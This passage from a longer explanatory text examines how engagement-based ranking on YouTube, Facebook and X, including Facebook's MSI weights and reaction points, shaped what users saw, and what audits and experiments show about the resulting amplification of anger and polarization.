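In 2012 YouTube therefore began to count watch time. Suppose that 10% of the people shown one video click on it and watch for 30 seconds on average, while 4% of those shown another click and watch for five minutes. The second video gets fewer clicks but more watch time, with an average of 12 seconds per person shown it against 3 for the first. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes a later version of the ranking model, which was trained to distinguish videos that users had clicked from those they had ignored, with each clicked video weighted by how long the user watched. The model's output then approximated expected watch time rather than the chance of a click.

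Views fell by 20% as soon as YouTube made the change, according to Goodrow. The change would have counted as a failure under the old target, but YouTube kept it because it no longer believed that a view was worth much by itself.

Watch time is also a flawed metric, because people regret some of the time they spend watching. Goodrow admits he has stayed up late watching random videos instead of learning something. YouTube added surveys that ask users to rate a video from one to five stars, and it counts time as "valued watchtime" only if the video gets four or five. Most viewers never fill in a survey, so YouTube uses another model to predict their answers. It checks this model against survey answers withheld from training.

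Surveys come closer to the goal than clicks or minutes watched, because users give their own opinion. But the feed mostly uses predicted answers, learned from the minority of users who respond, and those users may differ from everyone else. People may also rate a video differently right after watching it than they would a week later. Feeds still use the older signals alongside surveys, so a video can still rank higher because it is hard to turn off.

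X has recently moved towards the second of YouTube's three targets. In 2023 Narayanan was pleased that Twitter's formula didn't seem to include the time a user spends looking at a post, because people stare at trashy content that they would never share. By August 2026 the formula gave a small weight to each second of viewing. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reports that in October Musk announced a model that better predicts viewing time and another that finds posts people read to the end. X hasn't said how much influence the new models have. They should promote good explanations that few people bother to like, but also arguments that people can't look away from.

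### Facebook sets its weights in a month

Facebook's change of target is the best documented, because Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed a large set of internal documents in 2021. Most of what follows comes from journalists who read them. Haugen, a critic of the company, chose which documents to copy, but they include the staff's own measurements, and Facebook has disputed the interpretation more than the contents.

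Through 2017, Facebook's users commented, liked and reshared less and less, and for years they had been writing fewer posts of their own. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, The Wall Street Journal, 2021) reports that staff feared users would eventually leave. The staff never found out for certain why activity fell, but they suspected that video and other professional content was crowding out posts by friends.

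In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. He publicly presented the change as a way to improve well-being, citing research which suggested that passively consuming media was worse for people than interacting with others. He said that time on Facebook would probably fall as a result. According to the internal documents, Facebook also wanted to reverse the decline in engagement. It was therefore using one metric for two goals, and could achieve one without the other.

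Facebook chose the new target in November 2017 and had a first version ready by the end of the year, so staff had little time to design it. In an internal note from 21 December, staff asked how the company could use rigorous research to decide on the weight of a like or a comment "in a little over one month". *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (Metz, CNN, 2021) reports that Facebook combined surveys with data it already had to set the weights.

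The surveys asked more than 69,000 people in five countries which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and to receive. Respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. Many placed little value on having their posts reshared because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

Staff also used experiments that slightly increased the number of likes or comments some posts received. They used the results to predict how many more posts people would write after each kind of feedback. This is a sensible way to reverse a decline in posting, but it doesn't measure how meaningful an interaction is. A comment can receive a high weight because it prompts its recipient to post again, whether or not anyone valued the exchange.

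The weights for the first half of 2018 were:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 or 30 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Metz reports 15 points for the RSVP, while Hagey and Horwitz report 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on the two people's relationship, such as 0.5 if their only connection was a shared group and 0.3 if they were strangers. These multipliers reflect the survey's main finding. The points for reshares fit the surveys less well, since a reshare with enough text earned as much as a comment.

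A comment counted as significant if it contained at least five different tokens, which are roughly words, so both "I'm so sorry for your loss" and "You people are complete idiots" qualified. Such an insult from a stranger would still have been worth 30 × 0.3, or 9 points. The surveys had asked about types of interaction, but Jenna Burrell of the research organisation Data & Society told Metz that the note doesn't mention asking users about the content of posts or comments.

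Facebook told Metz that a significant amount of internal and external research had led to MSI, and that the company had tested three strengths of the formula on some users before launch. It also said the change was less radical than it sounds, because earlier rankings had also used likes, comments and shares. But because a test before launch only measures how users respond to posts that already exist, it can't show what publishers and political parties will write once they have worked out the new rules.

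### What improved and what got worse

An internal Facebook review from November 2019 found that MSI had been good for most metrics during 2018, including interactions between users, the number of daily users and revenue. Metz writes that users spent more time looking at their feeds, while Hagey and Horwitz write that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Both may be right, since the News Feed is only part of Facebook, or the two news reports may draw on separate tests.

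The success did not extend to every country, and it did not last. In April 2018 staff found that MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and by September they had put more video back into the feed in 11 countries. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that MSI no longer increased the number of visits. Ethan Zuckerman, who studies media and social change at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, pointed out to Metz that in some countries, such as Myanmar, people use Facebook more for news than for keeping up with friends. A formula designed around friendship may work poorly there.

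Users were less satisfied than the metrics suggested. In repeated surveys during the summer of 2018, many said the quality of their feeds had declined. One memo found that content from close connections was more trustworthy and more meaningful to users than posts from distant acquaintances. But according to Hagey and Horwitz, the rewards for comments and reshares outweighed this benefit.

Publishers quickly noticed what was being rewarded. In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the most divisive posts were going viral. He cited a BuzzFeed article called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race or attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it. If all the comments were long enough to count as significant, they were worth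 as much as 480,000 likes from the same people. Peretti wrote that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform", while news videos and articles about self-care or animals did poorly.

BuzzFeed had reason to dislike the change, because its traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018 compared with the previous six months, though Breitbart lost 46% and the local news site Topix 53%. But Peretti was complaining about a post that had done well, which makes his email more credible than a complaint about lost readers.

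In a November 2018 memo, Facebook's data scientists reported that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments under them were more negative, and that the same was true of 13 other popular publishers and domains. This correlation doesn't show that the comments caused the clicks, since a contentious subject could attract both angry comments and curious readers. The distinction hardly matters to a publisher, because contentious subjects would attract more clicks either way. The data scientists warned that some publishers would choose such subjects to their audience's detriment.

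Political parties in several countries described the same incentive to Facebook, according to an April 2019 report by two of the company's researchers. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the share of its posts that were negative rose from 50% to 80% after the change, and it blamed the algorithm. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Some parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on Facebook.

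Politicians who run negative campaigns have a motive to blame somebody else, and the 80% is one team's estimate of its own behaviour. Hagey and Horwitz also cite research by Constella Intelligence, a security company, which found that insults and threats on public Spanish pages about politics and society rose by 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017. The clashes alone could have caused that increase. The parties' accounts are better evidence, because parties in Poland and Spain gave similar explanations and the researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India.

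MSI therefore suffered from both mismeasurement and over-optimisation. An angry five-word comment was never a sign of a meaningful interaction, and publishers and political parties then learned to provoke more of these comments.

### Five points for anger

Reaction emojis had caused trouble even before MSI. Facebook introduced "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry" in 2016, and from 2017 its ranking counted each as five likes, according to The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (2021). Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji takes a little more effort than tapping "like" and so reflects a stronger response. It probably does, but that response can be dislike. One employee asked whether the higher weight would fill the News Feed with more controversial than agreeable content (Nieman Lab, 2021).

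In 2019 Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. Cho (2022) notes in *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design* that "angry" was the least used of the emojis, yet it was much more frequent on such posts. "Wow" and "haha" were also more common on toxic content and misinformation. Some of the angry users may have been objecting to a falsehood, in which case the formula showed it to more people because they objected.

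The same emoji can also mean different things in different places. An internal note from December 2019 reported that people in Myanmar found it insulting when someone reacted with a "haha" to a serious post. All reactions still had equal weight then.

Facebook later cut the weight of "angry" to 1.5 points and, around October 2020, to zero. With the change to zero, it also planned to stop counting deleted and single-character comments. Facebook chose zero partly for non-scientific reasons. According to a July 2020 proposal, staff had asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend to outsiders.

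Cutting the points for anger to zero seems to have worked. Company data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active on Facebook as before. The extra points for anger had therefore made the feed worse for about three years without any clear gain in engagement.

### Why the angry post still wins

Removing points for anger doesn't remove anger from the score, because angry people also comment. Consider two posts and a user who might respond to either, leaving out the multipliers for relationships and using the MSI points as ranking weights. For Post A, a friend's holiday photo, the probabilities of a like, a reaction and a significant comment are 0.10, 0.01 and 0.002. Post B is a political provocation, with probabilities of 0.03, 0.03 and 0.01. At the original weights the scores are:

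Post A: 0.10 × 1 + 0.01 × 5 + 0.002 × 30 = 0.21

Post B: 0.03 × 1 + 0.03 × 5 + 0.01 × 30 = 0.48

The user is more than three times as likely to like Post A, but Post B gets more than twice the score. Suppose all the reactions to Post B are angry, none of the reactions to Post A are, and other reactions stay at 5 points. The table shows how the scores change with the weights. The cut in the comment weight to 10 points is hypothetical, unlike the cuts in the angry-reaction weight.

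| Points for an angry reaction | Points for a comment | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| 1.5 | 30 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 30 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| 0 | 10 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

With angry reactions weighted at zero, Post B still leads by 0.33 to 0.21, because most of its score comes from comments. Post A wins only when the weights for angry reactions and comments both fall, and even with angry reactions at zero, a comment has to be worth less than 15 points.

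In a real feed, many pairs of posts would have closer scores than these two, so removing the points for anger would change the order of some of them. That is consistent with the improvement Facebook measured. But an angry emoji is unusually easy to interpret, because the user has in effect labelled the response as anger. A formula that counts five words can't distinguish a furious comment from a kind one. Lowering the weight for comments therefore also penalises posts that start good conversations, which MSI was supposed to encourage.

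Facebook could also reduce a post's score after a classifier like those in the earlier sections had identified it as bad. The usual penalty halved the score, which pushed most bad posts well down the feed. A few posts, however, had scores as high as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to reach the top. Even a perfect classifier would not have prevented this, because the penalty was too small for those posts. One employee wrote of the "scary thought" that the demotions for civic content weren't working.

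### Judging the repair by the old number

Reshares worried the staff more than any other part of MSI. Researchers wrote in internal memos that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common in reshared posts. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Others later focused on downstream MSI, a component that raised a post's score if the model predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. A post could therefore score higher because of arguments that its first reader would never see.

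Early tests showed that reducing downstream MSI for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. When Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, proposed extending it to other subjects, Zuckerberg was open to a test but not to a broad launch. Stepanov wrote in a memo on the meeting that the company wouldn't go ahead "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

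Under that condition, Facebook would judge a fix for the disputed metric by the metric itself. If MSI counts angry arguments as meaningful, a change that reduces them will lower MSI, and a more effective change will lower it further. By the same rule, YouTube would have gone back to counting clicks in 2012, when views fell by a fifth. Facebook may have had good reasons to worry about losing comments between friends, but a fall in total MSI can't show whether Facebook is losing those comments or the arguments.

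Facebook spokesman Andy Stone told Hagey and Horwitz that a ranking change wasn't the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing since long before Facebook existed. This is a fair answer to anyone who claims that MSI created polarisation, but it doesn't address the staff's narrower complaint that the formula rewarded publishers and parties for making people angry.

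Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering at Facebook, came closer to conceding that point, saying that people find ways to exploit any optimisation and that the company employs a team to find and reduce the damage. In August 2021 Facebook announced it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share political content. Backstrom said it had concluded that, for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits.

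## Measuring whether a feed amplifies harmful content

Facebook's staff could study their ranking with internal data. Outside researchers usually have to collect posts from users' feeds, decide which are harmful, and compare the share of harmful posts with the share that a different feed, the baseline, would have shown. Amplification is the difference between the two shares.

Most audits use the chronological feed as their baseline. It contains only posts from accounts the user follows, so if the ranked feed has a higher share of angry posts, the user's choice of accounts can't fully explain the difference. But a chronological feed isn't neutral, because accounts that post constantly take up more of it, and the user may have discovered some of those accounts through the ranked feed.

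*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* uses a different baseline, comparing the videos that TikTok recommended to bots with what the videos' views, likes, comments and shares would predict. This comparison can reveal a political skew that popularity doesn't explain, but it can't reveal harm from ranking by engagement, because the baseline itself ranks by engagement.

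An audit also needs a way to judge which posts are harmful. If it uses a toxicity classifier that treats swearing as a sign of toxicity, it will make the same mistake. When friendly posts with swearing get many likes and the feed ranks them higher, the audit may wrongly count this as amplifying toxicity. Users understand their own feeds better than a classifier does, but their politics affects which posts they see as hostile.

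Researchers can measure what users saw, how they felt immediately afterwards, or what they believe weeks later. A feed might show people much more hostility without changing their opinions, so a result for one of these outcomes is weak evidence about the others.

### What Twitter's ranking added

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) measured the first two outcomes on Twitter (now X) in February 2023. The researchers recruited 806 American users. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets in each user's ranked feed and hid them from the user. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then rated all the tweets in random order.

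For every tweet, users rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If they considered a tweet political, they also judged whether its author was hostile to the other side (the "out-group"), and how it made them feel about each side. These are the differences between the ranked and the chronological feed:

| Outcome | Difference in SD |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
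| Hostility to the political out-group | +0.24 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a shift of 0.47 SD would put the ranked feed's average at about the 68th percentile of the chronological feed. A shift of 0.06 SD would put it at about the 52nd, a difference few users would notice. Among political tweets, expressed anger rose by 0.75 SD, much more than any other emotion.

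Readers felt more of all four emotions in the survey (happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety) with the ranked feed. Milli and colleagues had predicted that it would make readers happier and less angry, because platforms test their rankings for whether users come back.

GPT-4 also rated the tweets' emotions and politics, with broadly similar results. This is a useful check because it doesn't rely on users' judgments of their own feeds, although GPT-4 has its own biases and received only the text, without images or linked pages.

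The last two rows of the table are the most relevant to whether engagement is a good proxy. Twitter's own experiments had shown that ranking made users spend more time on the site. Yet users valued the ranked tweets only slightly more than the chronological ones, and they valued the ranked political tweets less than the chronological political ones. The small overall gain presumably came from non-political tweets. Engagement was therefore of some use as a proxy for what users wanted, but it failed on politics, where the ranking selected for anger.

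The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey, and they read and rated every tweet instead of scrolling past most of them. The results also come from one period, under a ranking that X has since replaced. Other audits had similar findings, however. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) lists several, including a 2023 audit that found the ranked timeline favoured emotional and toxic content, and others that found it amplified low-credibility content.

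### A feed made from users' own ratings

Milli and colleagues also used users' ratings of each tweet to simulate a feed that followed stated preferences. They scored a tweet 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want more. The simulated feed consisted of the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty tweets the user had rated, with ties broken at random.

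This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's ranking, and users felt happier reading it. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. Hostility fell because the feed showed fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Users' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between this feed and Twitter's.

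The simulated feed is probably better if the operator wants users to be glad they read it. It does much less to reduce hostility between political camps, because people evidently don't mind hostility aimed at their opponents.

The researchers avoided most of this problem by breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility. Ties were common because there were only three possible scores. This change greatly reduced hostile content without showing users more from their own side. The evidence is exploratory because nobody used either feed. Twitter's ranking had also chosen about half the tweets in the pool, so the pool may have contained few civil tweets from the other side.

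### Values, replies and X's answer

Asking users to rate every post is impractical for a real platform. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) instead compares feeds with users' personal values, which are more general than ratings of individual posts. This is the study Nikita Bier responded to in August 2026. The researchers collected the For You and chronological feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024 and scored the posts on 19 values, such as tolerance and hedonism, from a standard psychological scale.

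People mostly followed accounts that matched their values, but X was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that matched them. *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, an article by the researchers republished by Fast Company Middle East, reports that X was most likely to promote posts about upholding tradition, following rules and keeping society safe, and most likely to demote posts about looking after people, being dependable or protecting nature.

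Descriptions of the study differ on how the researchers determined users' values. Stanford HAI says that users completed a survey, while the researchers write in their article that they compared the feeds with values expressed in users' own posts. The difference matters because people may not post about what they care about most.

The researchers attribute the mismatch to replies. Users mostly liked and reposted content that fitted their values, but they often replied to content that didn't. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media, but they seemed to influence X's ranking more than likes did. That is plausible, since X weighted a reply 27 times as heavily as a like in 2023. If it still did, and all other interactions were likes, replies would account for about two-thirds of the total weight.

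The study is observational, so it can't establish that the replies caused the mismatch. The content that X amplified clashed with users' values more than four times as strongly for Democrats as for Republicans. In their article, the researchers attribute this difference to Democrats objecting more to the posts they reply to. Epstein was more cautious with 404 Media, saying that there might simply be more right-wing content on X. A ranking that promoted conservative posts to everyone would also produce a larger mismatch for Democrats, even without angry replies. X amplified values such as tradition and social order, which is consistent with that explanation.

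Bier's response makes the researchers' explanation more convincing than the correlations alone do. He admitted that angry replies had spread ragebait, although he wrote that this was "no longer true", and a former head of product had little reason to invent such an admission. But it doesn't explain the difference between the parties.

X made its change in July 2026, almost two years after the researchers collected their data, so the study can't show whether the change worked. X did not say how it would measure success when Bier announced the boost for friends, according to Digital Trends' *X is teaching its AI algorithm something social networks once understood*. X had not formally responded to the study when Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* appeared. Bier reported a tenfold drop in ragebait. Outsiders could test that claim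 by repeating the comparison on current feeds, but they would have to account for other changes to the ranking since 2024.

### Meta's 2020 experiments

An angry tweet might put somebody in a bad mood for a minute and have no further effect. To find out whether feeds change opinions, researchers need to randomly assign people to different feeds and survey them later. The largest such experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US presidential election, in a collaboration between academics and Meta, which owns both platforms.

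One of them, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), compared users given a chronological feed with users who kept the ranked one. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA (2023). Users with the ranked feed spent 73% more time on the platforms than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, according to the academics' press release, included in Scimex's *Facebook and Instagram 'echo chambers' may not be driving our political polarisation*. The chronological feed therefore cut users' time on the platforms by about a fifth.

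On Facebook, the chronological feed contained 43% less uncivil content than the ranked feed, but 15% more political content and 69% more content from untrustworthy sources. The ranked feed therefore contained about 1.75 times as much uncivil content as the chronological feed, but only about 0.6 times as much content from untrustworthy sources. Whether Facebook's ranking amplifies harmful content depends on the kind of content. Uncivil and untrustworthy content each started at a low level, around 3% of the feed, and on Instagram the chronological feed did not reduce incivility.

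Despite these changes, affective polarization, the gap between people's feelings towards their own side and the other, did not change significantly over three months. Neither did users' political knowledge or positions on issues. Two related Facebook experiments also did not shift political attitudes. One removed reshared posts, which more than halved the political news in people's feeds and left them knowing less about the news. The other, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users.

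Meta paid for the research but could not block the findings. The academics concluded that changing a feed for a few months is unlikely to change political attitudes. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, went further, saying there was little evidence that social media causes harmful affective polarization. Andrew Lensen, a computer scientist at Victoria University of Wellington, said in a comment published by Scimex that the studies did not show this.

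In a 2023 blog post, Tom Cunningham explains how little the experiments could rule out. Their margin of error for affective polarization was about 0.03 SD, and the surveys measured people, on average, about six weeks into the experiment. Affective polarization in the United States grew by 1.1 SD over 40 years, or roughly 0.003 SD every six weeks if spread evenly. Even if feeds had caused all of that growth, six more weeks of the usual feed would have added only about a tenth of what the experiments could detect. A larger effect would have appeared only if switching the ranking off had quickly undone years of earlier influence.

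The participants' friends and families also kept their usual feeds, and Facebook had already reduced partisan content before the election. Cunningham roughly estimates that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what such experiments measure. If the measured effect were just below the detection limit, the total effect could then be 0.3 to 0.6 SD, a substantial part of the 40-year rise.

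Cunningham nevertheless doubts that social media caused most of the rise in American polarization, for reasons unrelated to the experiments. Polarization had been growing for two decades before social media existed. Between 1996 and 2012 it grew fastest in the groups least likely to use the internet. Many other countries with social media have seen no similar rise. These are good reasons to doubt that feeds are the main cause, but they don't show that feeds have no political effect.

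### Switching the algorithm on and off

Meta's experiments only tested taking the ranked feed away from people already used to it. On X, some users had chosen the chronological feed, so researchers could also test switching people to the ranked one. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned American X users to one feed or the other for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Of those, 4,965 completed the final survey. About three-quarters had previously used the ranked feed, X's default.

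Switching to the ranked feed moved people's opinions in a conservative direction. Switching away from it did not move them back:

| | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched to ranked feed | Stayed on ranked feed | Switched to chronological feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
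| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on moved opinions 0.12 SD in the conservative direction on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. Switching it off had an effect of 0.02 SD in the same direction, well within the margin of error. Affective polarization did not change in either case. The 0.12 SD shift is small for any one person but large for seven weeks of a different feed.

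Gauthier and colleagues think the difference comes mainly from the accounts people follow. Compared with the chronological feed, X's ranking showed users about 20% more conservative posts and 27% more posts by political activists, but 58% fewer from news organisations. People who switched to it were more likely to start following conservative activists. Turning the algorithm off does not undo those follows, so the accounts also appeared in these people's chronological feeds, which contained 60% more conservative posts than those of people who had never switched.

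This explanation makes the Meta and X results compatible. By 2020, Facebook's ranking had had years to influence whom users followed, and a chronological feed drew on the same accounts. Meta's experiments and the switch-off half of the X experiment therefore tested roughly the same thing, and neither found an effect on attitudes. The studies also agree about affective polarization. X's ranking changed opinions on news topics such as the Trump investigations and the war in Ukraine, which people probably hold less firmly than their feelings about the two parties.

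The chronological feed also becomes a weaker baseline if a ranking leads users to follow angrier accounts, because their chronological feeds then become angrier too and the difference between the feeds shrinks. An audit like that of Milli and colleagues could then underestimate how much the ranking has changed what people see.

The explanation isn't certain. People who had chosen the chronological feed were somewhat older and better educated than the others and used X more for news. Adjusting for such traits did not remove the asymmetry, but people who dislike algorithms may also differ in ways the surveys did not record. They may also have used the ranked feed before. The researchers never turned the ranked feed on and then off for the same person, so they inferred its lasting effect by comparing different groups. The evidence on followed accounts comes from only 556 of the 1,206 people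 who had started on the chronological feed.

A shift towards conservative opinions isn't a harm in itself, and a different ranking might have pushed people to the left. The effect seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed. The result matters to operators because it shows that a ranking can change users' opinions and whom they follow, and that offering a chronological feed afterwards may not undo it.

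The measurement problem is even clearer in studies where people quit a platform altogether. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which leaving Facebook reduced "political polarization". Cunningham points out that much of this effect came from a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. People who have left Facebook naturally see less such news there. Without that question, the effect halved and was no longer statistically significant. The experiment's two measures of affective polarization also showed no significant change.

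### Do people already want extreme content?

The best-known argument that users, not algorithms, are responsible for extreme content concerns YouTube. Critics had said its recommendations led people down "rabbit holes" of ever more radical videos. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) recorded what 1,181 Americans watched in 2020. Most viewing of alternative and extremist channels came from a small group who already scored high on measures of gender and racial resentment. They often subscribed to the channels or arrived through links on other websites.

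Subscriptions and outside links are choices, so this is good evidence that people who watch extremist channels often go looking for them. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* points out that this doesn't rule out the possibility that YouTube helped them discover the channels in the first place. If recommendations can lead people to subscribe, as X's ranking led people to follow activists, then counting a later visit as the user's own choice hides YouTube's earlier influence. Settling this would require data on how each viewer first came across the channel.

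Automated viewers can separate the effect of recommendations from that of personal taste. *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) used 100,000 of them. Each watched 100 videos with a particular political slant, then collected the recommendations on its homepage and followed the "up next" suggestions for up to 20 videos. The researchers estimated a video's slant from the politicians and other public figures followed by people who had shared it on Twitter, on a scale from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right).

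YouTube adapted its recommendations to what the automated viewers had watched. The first homepage recommendation was very right-wing for 65.5% of very right-wing viewers and very left-wing for 58% of very left-wing ones. But following the recommendations led to only slightly more extreme videos. The average slant went from 0.77 to 0.79 for very right-wing viewers and from −0.75 to −0.79 for very left-wing ones.

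Channels the researchers listed as problematic, including conspiracy and white-identity channels, were recommended more often further along the trail, but never made up more than 2.5% of recommendations. About a third of the automated viewers still came across at least one, as did up to 40% of the very right-wing viewers. A small share can add up to that because if each recommendation has a 2.5% chance of being problematic, a trail of 20 has about a 40% chance of including at least one.

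*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi et al., 2024) used a different baseline, the viewing choices of real users. Its bots first copied users' viewing histories. Some then kept copying the user, while others followed only YouTube's recommendations. On average, the bots that followed the recommendations watched less partisan content, and the difference was largest for the heaviest partisans. When a bot switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside each video adjusted within about 30 videos, though the homepage took longer.

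The two audits' findings on whether YouTube pushes people towards partisan content are compatible, although they seem to conflict. Suppose 90% of what a committed partisan chooses to watch is partisan, and 60% of the recommendations they receive are. Those recommendations are strongly slanted compared with a neutral selection, but following them would make the person's viewing more moderate. The comparison with the person's own choices is therefore relevant to whether YouTube makes their viewing more partisan, while the comparison with a neutral selection is relevant to what YouTube offers them.

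Older studies were less favourable to YouTube. *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* covers seven of them on extremist material, and six implicated the recommendations. Some of the older work used automated viewers with no viewing history, so it couldn't capture how YouTube treats actual users. YouTube also changed its algorithm in 2019, and Hosseinmardi et al. limit their conclusion to the period since then. The rabbit-hole theory may have been more accurate before the change, but it fits the more recent evidence poorly.

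The YouTube findings don't show that Twitter's ranking is harmless. The YouTube studies mostly measured whether people reach extremist channels, which is rare, while Milli and colleagues measured ordinary hostility from accounts that users had mostly chosen or might plausibly like. User demand can't fully explain their result either, because users said they wanted the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones.

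### What experiments on individuals can't see

An experiment that changes one person's feed but no one else's misses any effect the ranking has through other users. For example, if some readers respond to posts more than others do, a ranking that rewards responses gives those readers more influence over what everyone sees.

*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a small, purpose-built news site. Participants saw a ranked list of articles, clicked on one, and could then highlight it, which stood in for liking or sharing. Each click raised an article's popularity by 1 point, and at the strongest setting a highlight added another 100. The next participant saw a list updated with these points.

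People with more extreme views highlighted articles more often, so rewarding highlights can move extreme articles up the feed. Suppose 100 moderate readers click on a moderate article and two highlight it, while 10 extreme readers click on an extreme article and four highlight it. If each click adds one point, the moderate article leads 100 to 10 on clicks alone. If each highlight adds another 100 points, the extreme article leads 410 to 300, and moderate readers see it first.

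The researchers also personalised the list, so that left-wing, centrist and right-wing readers each saw a ranking based only on their own group's clicks. In both the left-wing and right-wing groups, moderates then saw what their group's more active extreme readers had promoted. When the researchers combined personalisation with a strong reward for highlights, people clicked on more extreme articles, and the two sides' choices moved further apart.

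The experiment measured clicks rather than opinions, and a highlight worth 100 clicks is an extreme setting. It compared having both features with having neither, so only the computer simulations can separate their effects. But it shows that a ranking can change what people read through the behaviour of other users, which an experiment on isolated individuals would not detect.

The other effect comes through what authors post. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people learn to post the kinds of messages a ranking rewards, which gradually changes what is available to everyone. If so, a study could correctly find no effect on the individual readers it tested even though the ranking had made the whole platform worse.

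Suppose 5% of posts would be hostile if no feed ranked by engagement. Authors then learn that hostility gets attention, and the share rises to 8%. The ranking selects from these posts and shows users a feed that is 12% hostile, while users with a chronological feed see the 8% that authors now write. An experiment that compares the two groups finds a difference of 4 percentage points. The ranking's full effect is 7 points:

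full effect = (12% − 8%) + (8% − 5%)

The experiment measures only the first bracket. It misses the second, the effect on authors, because both groups see posts by the same authors. A larger sample of users wouldn't help, since the hostile posts would still be in both groups' feeds.

Milli and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own study and say the long-term effects could be larger than those they measured. They also note that the same limit applies to Guess and colleagues' results on attitudes. The best evidence for the missing effect is still the kind Facebook collected after its 2018 change, when publishers and political parties said they were making more divisive posts because the ranking rewarded them. That evidence is largely people's explanations of their own behaviour, so it can't supply a number for the second bracket. To measure the effect, a platform would have to change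 the ranking for whole communities whose members mostly read each other's posts, wait long enough for authors to notice, and then compare what they write.

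## Replacing or limiting the engagement target

Platforms are reluctant to stop ranking by engagement because it keeps people using the product. In 2016 Twitter began keeping one group of users on a chronological feed, and these users saw about 38% fewer posts a day than others, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024). The paper came from a workshop with 18 people from large platforms, universities and a research institute. Some of its findings are statements by unnamed platforms, unsupported by published data, but few other sources describe what companies have learned privately. Most of the alternatives it covers keep the engagement predictions and add another term to the score.

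Changing the ranking formula alone may achieve little, because companies also use metrics to decide which changes to launch and whether a team has met its goals. If a platform adds a term for user satisfaction but launches only changes that raise engagement, later launches will tend to undo the benefit. Facebook had this problem when it allowed further cuts to downstream MSI only if they did not reduce MSI much.

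### Asking people about posts

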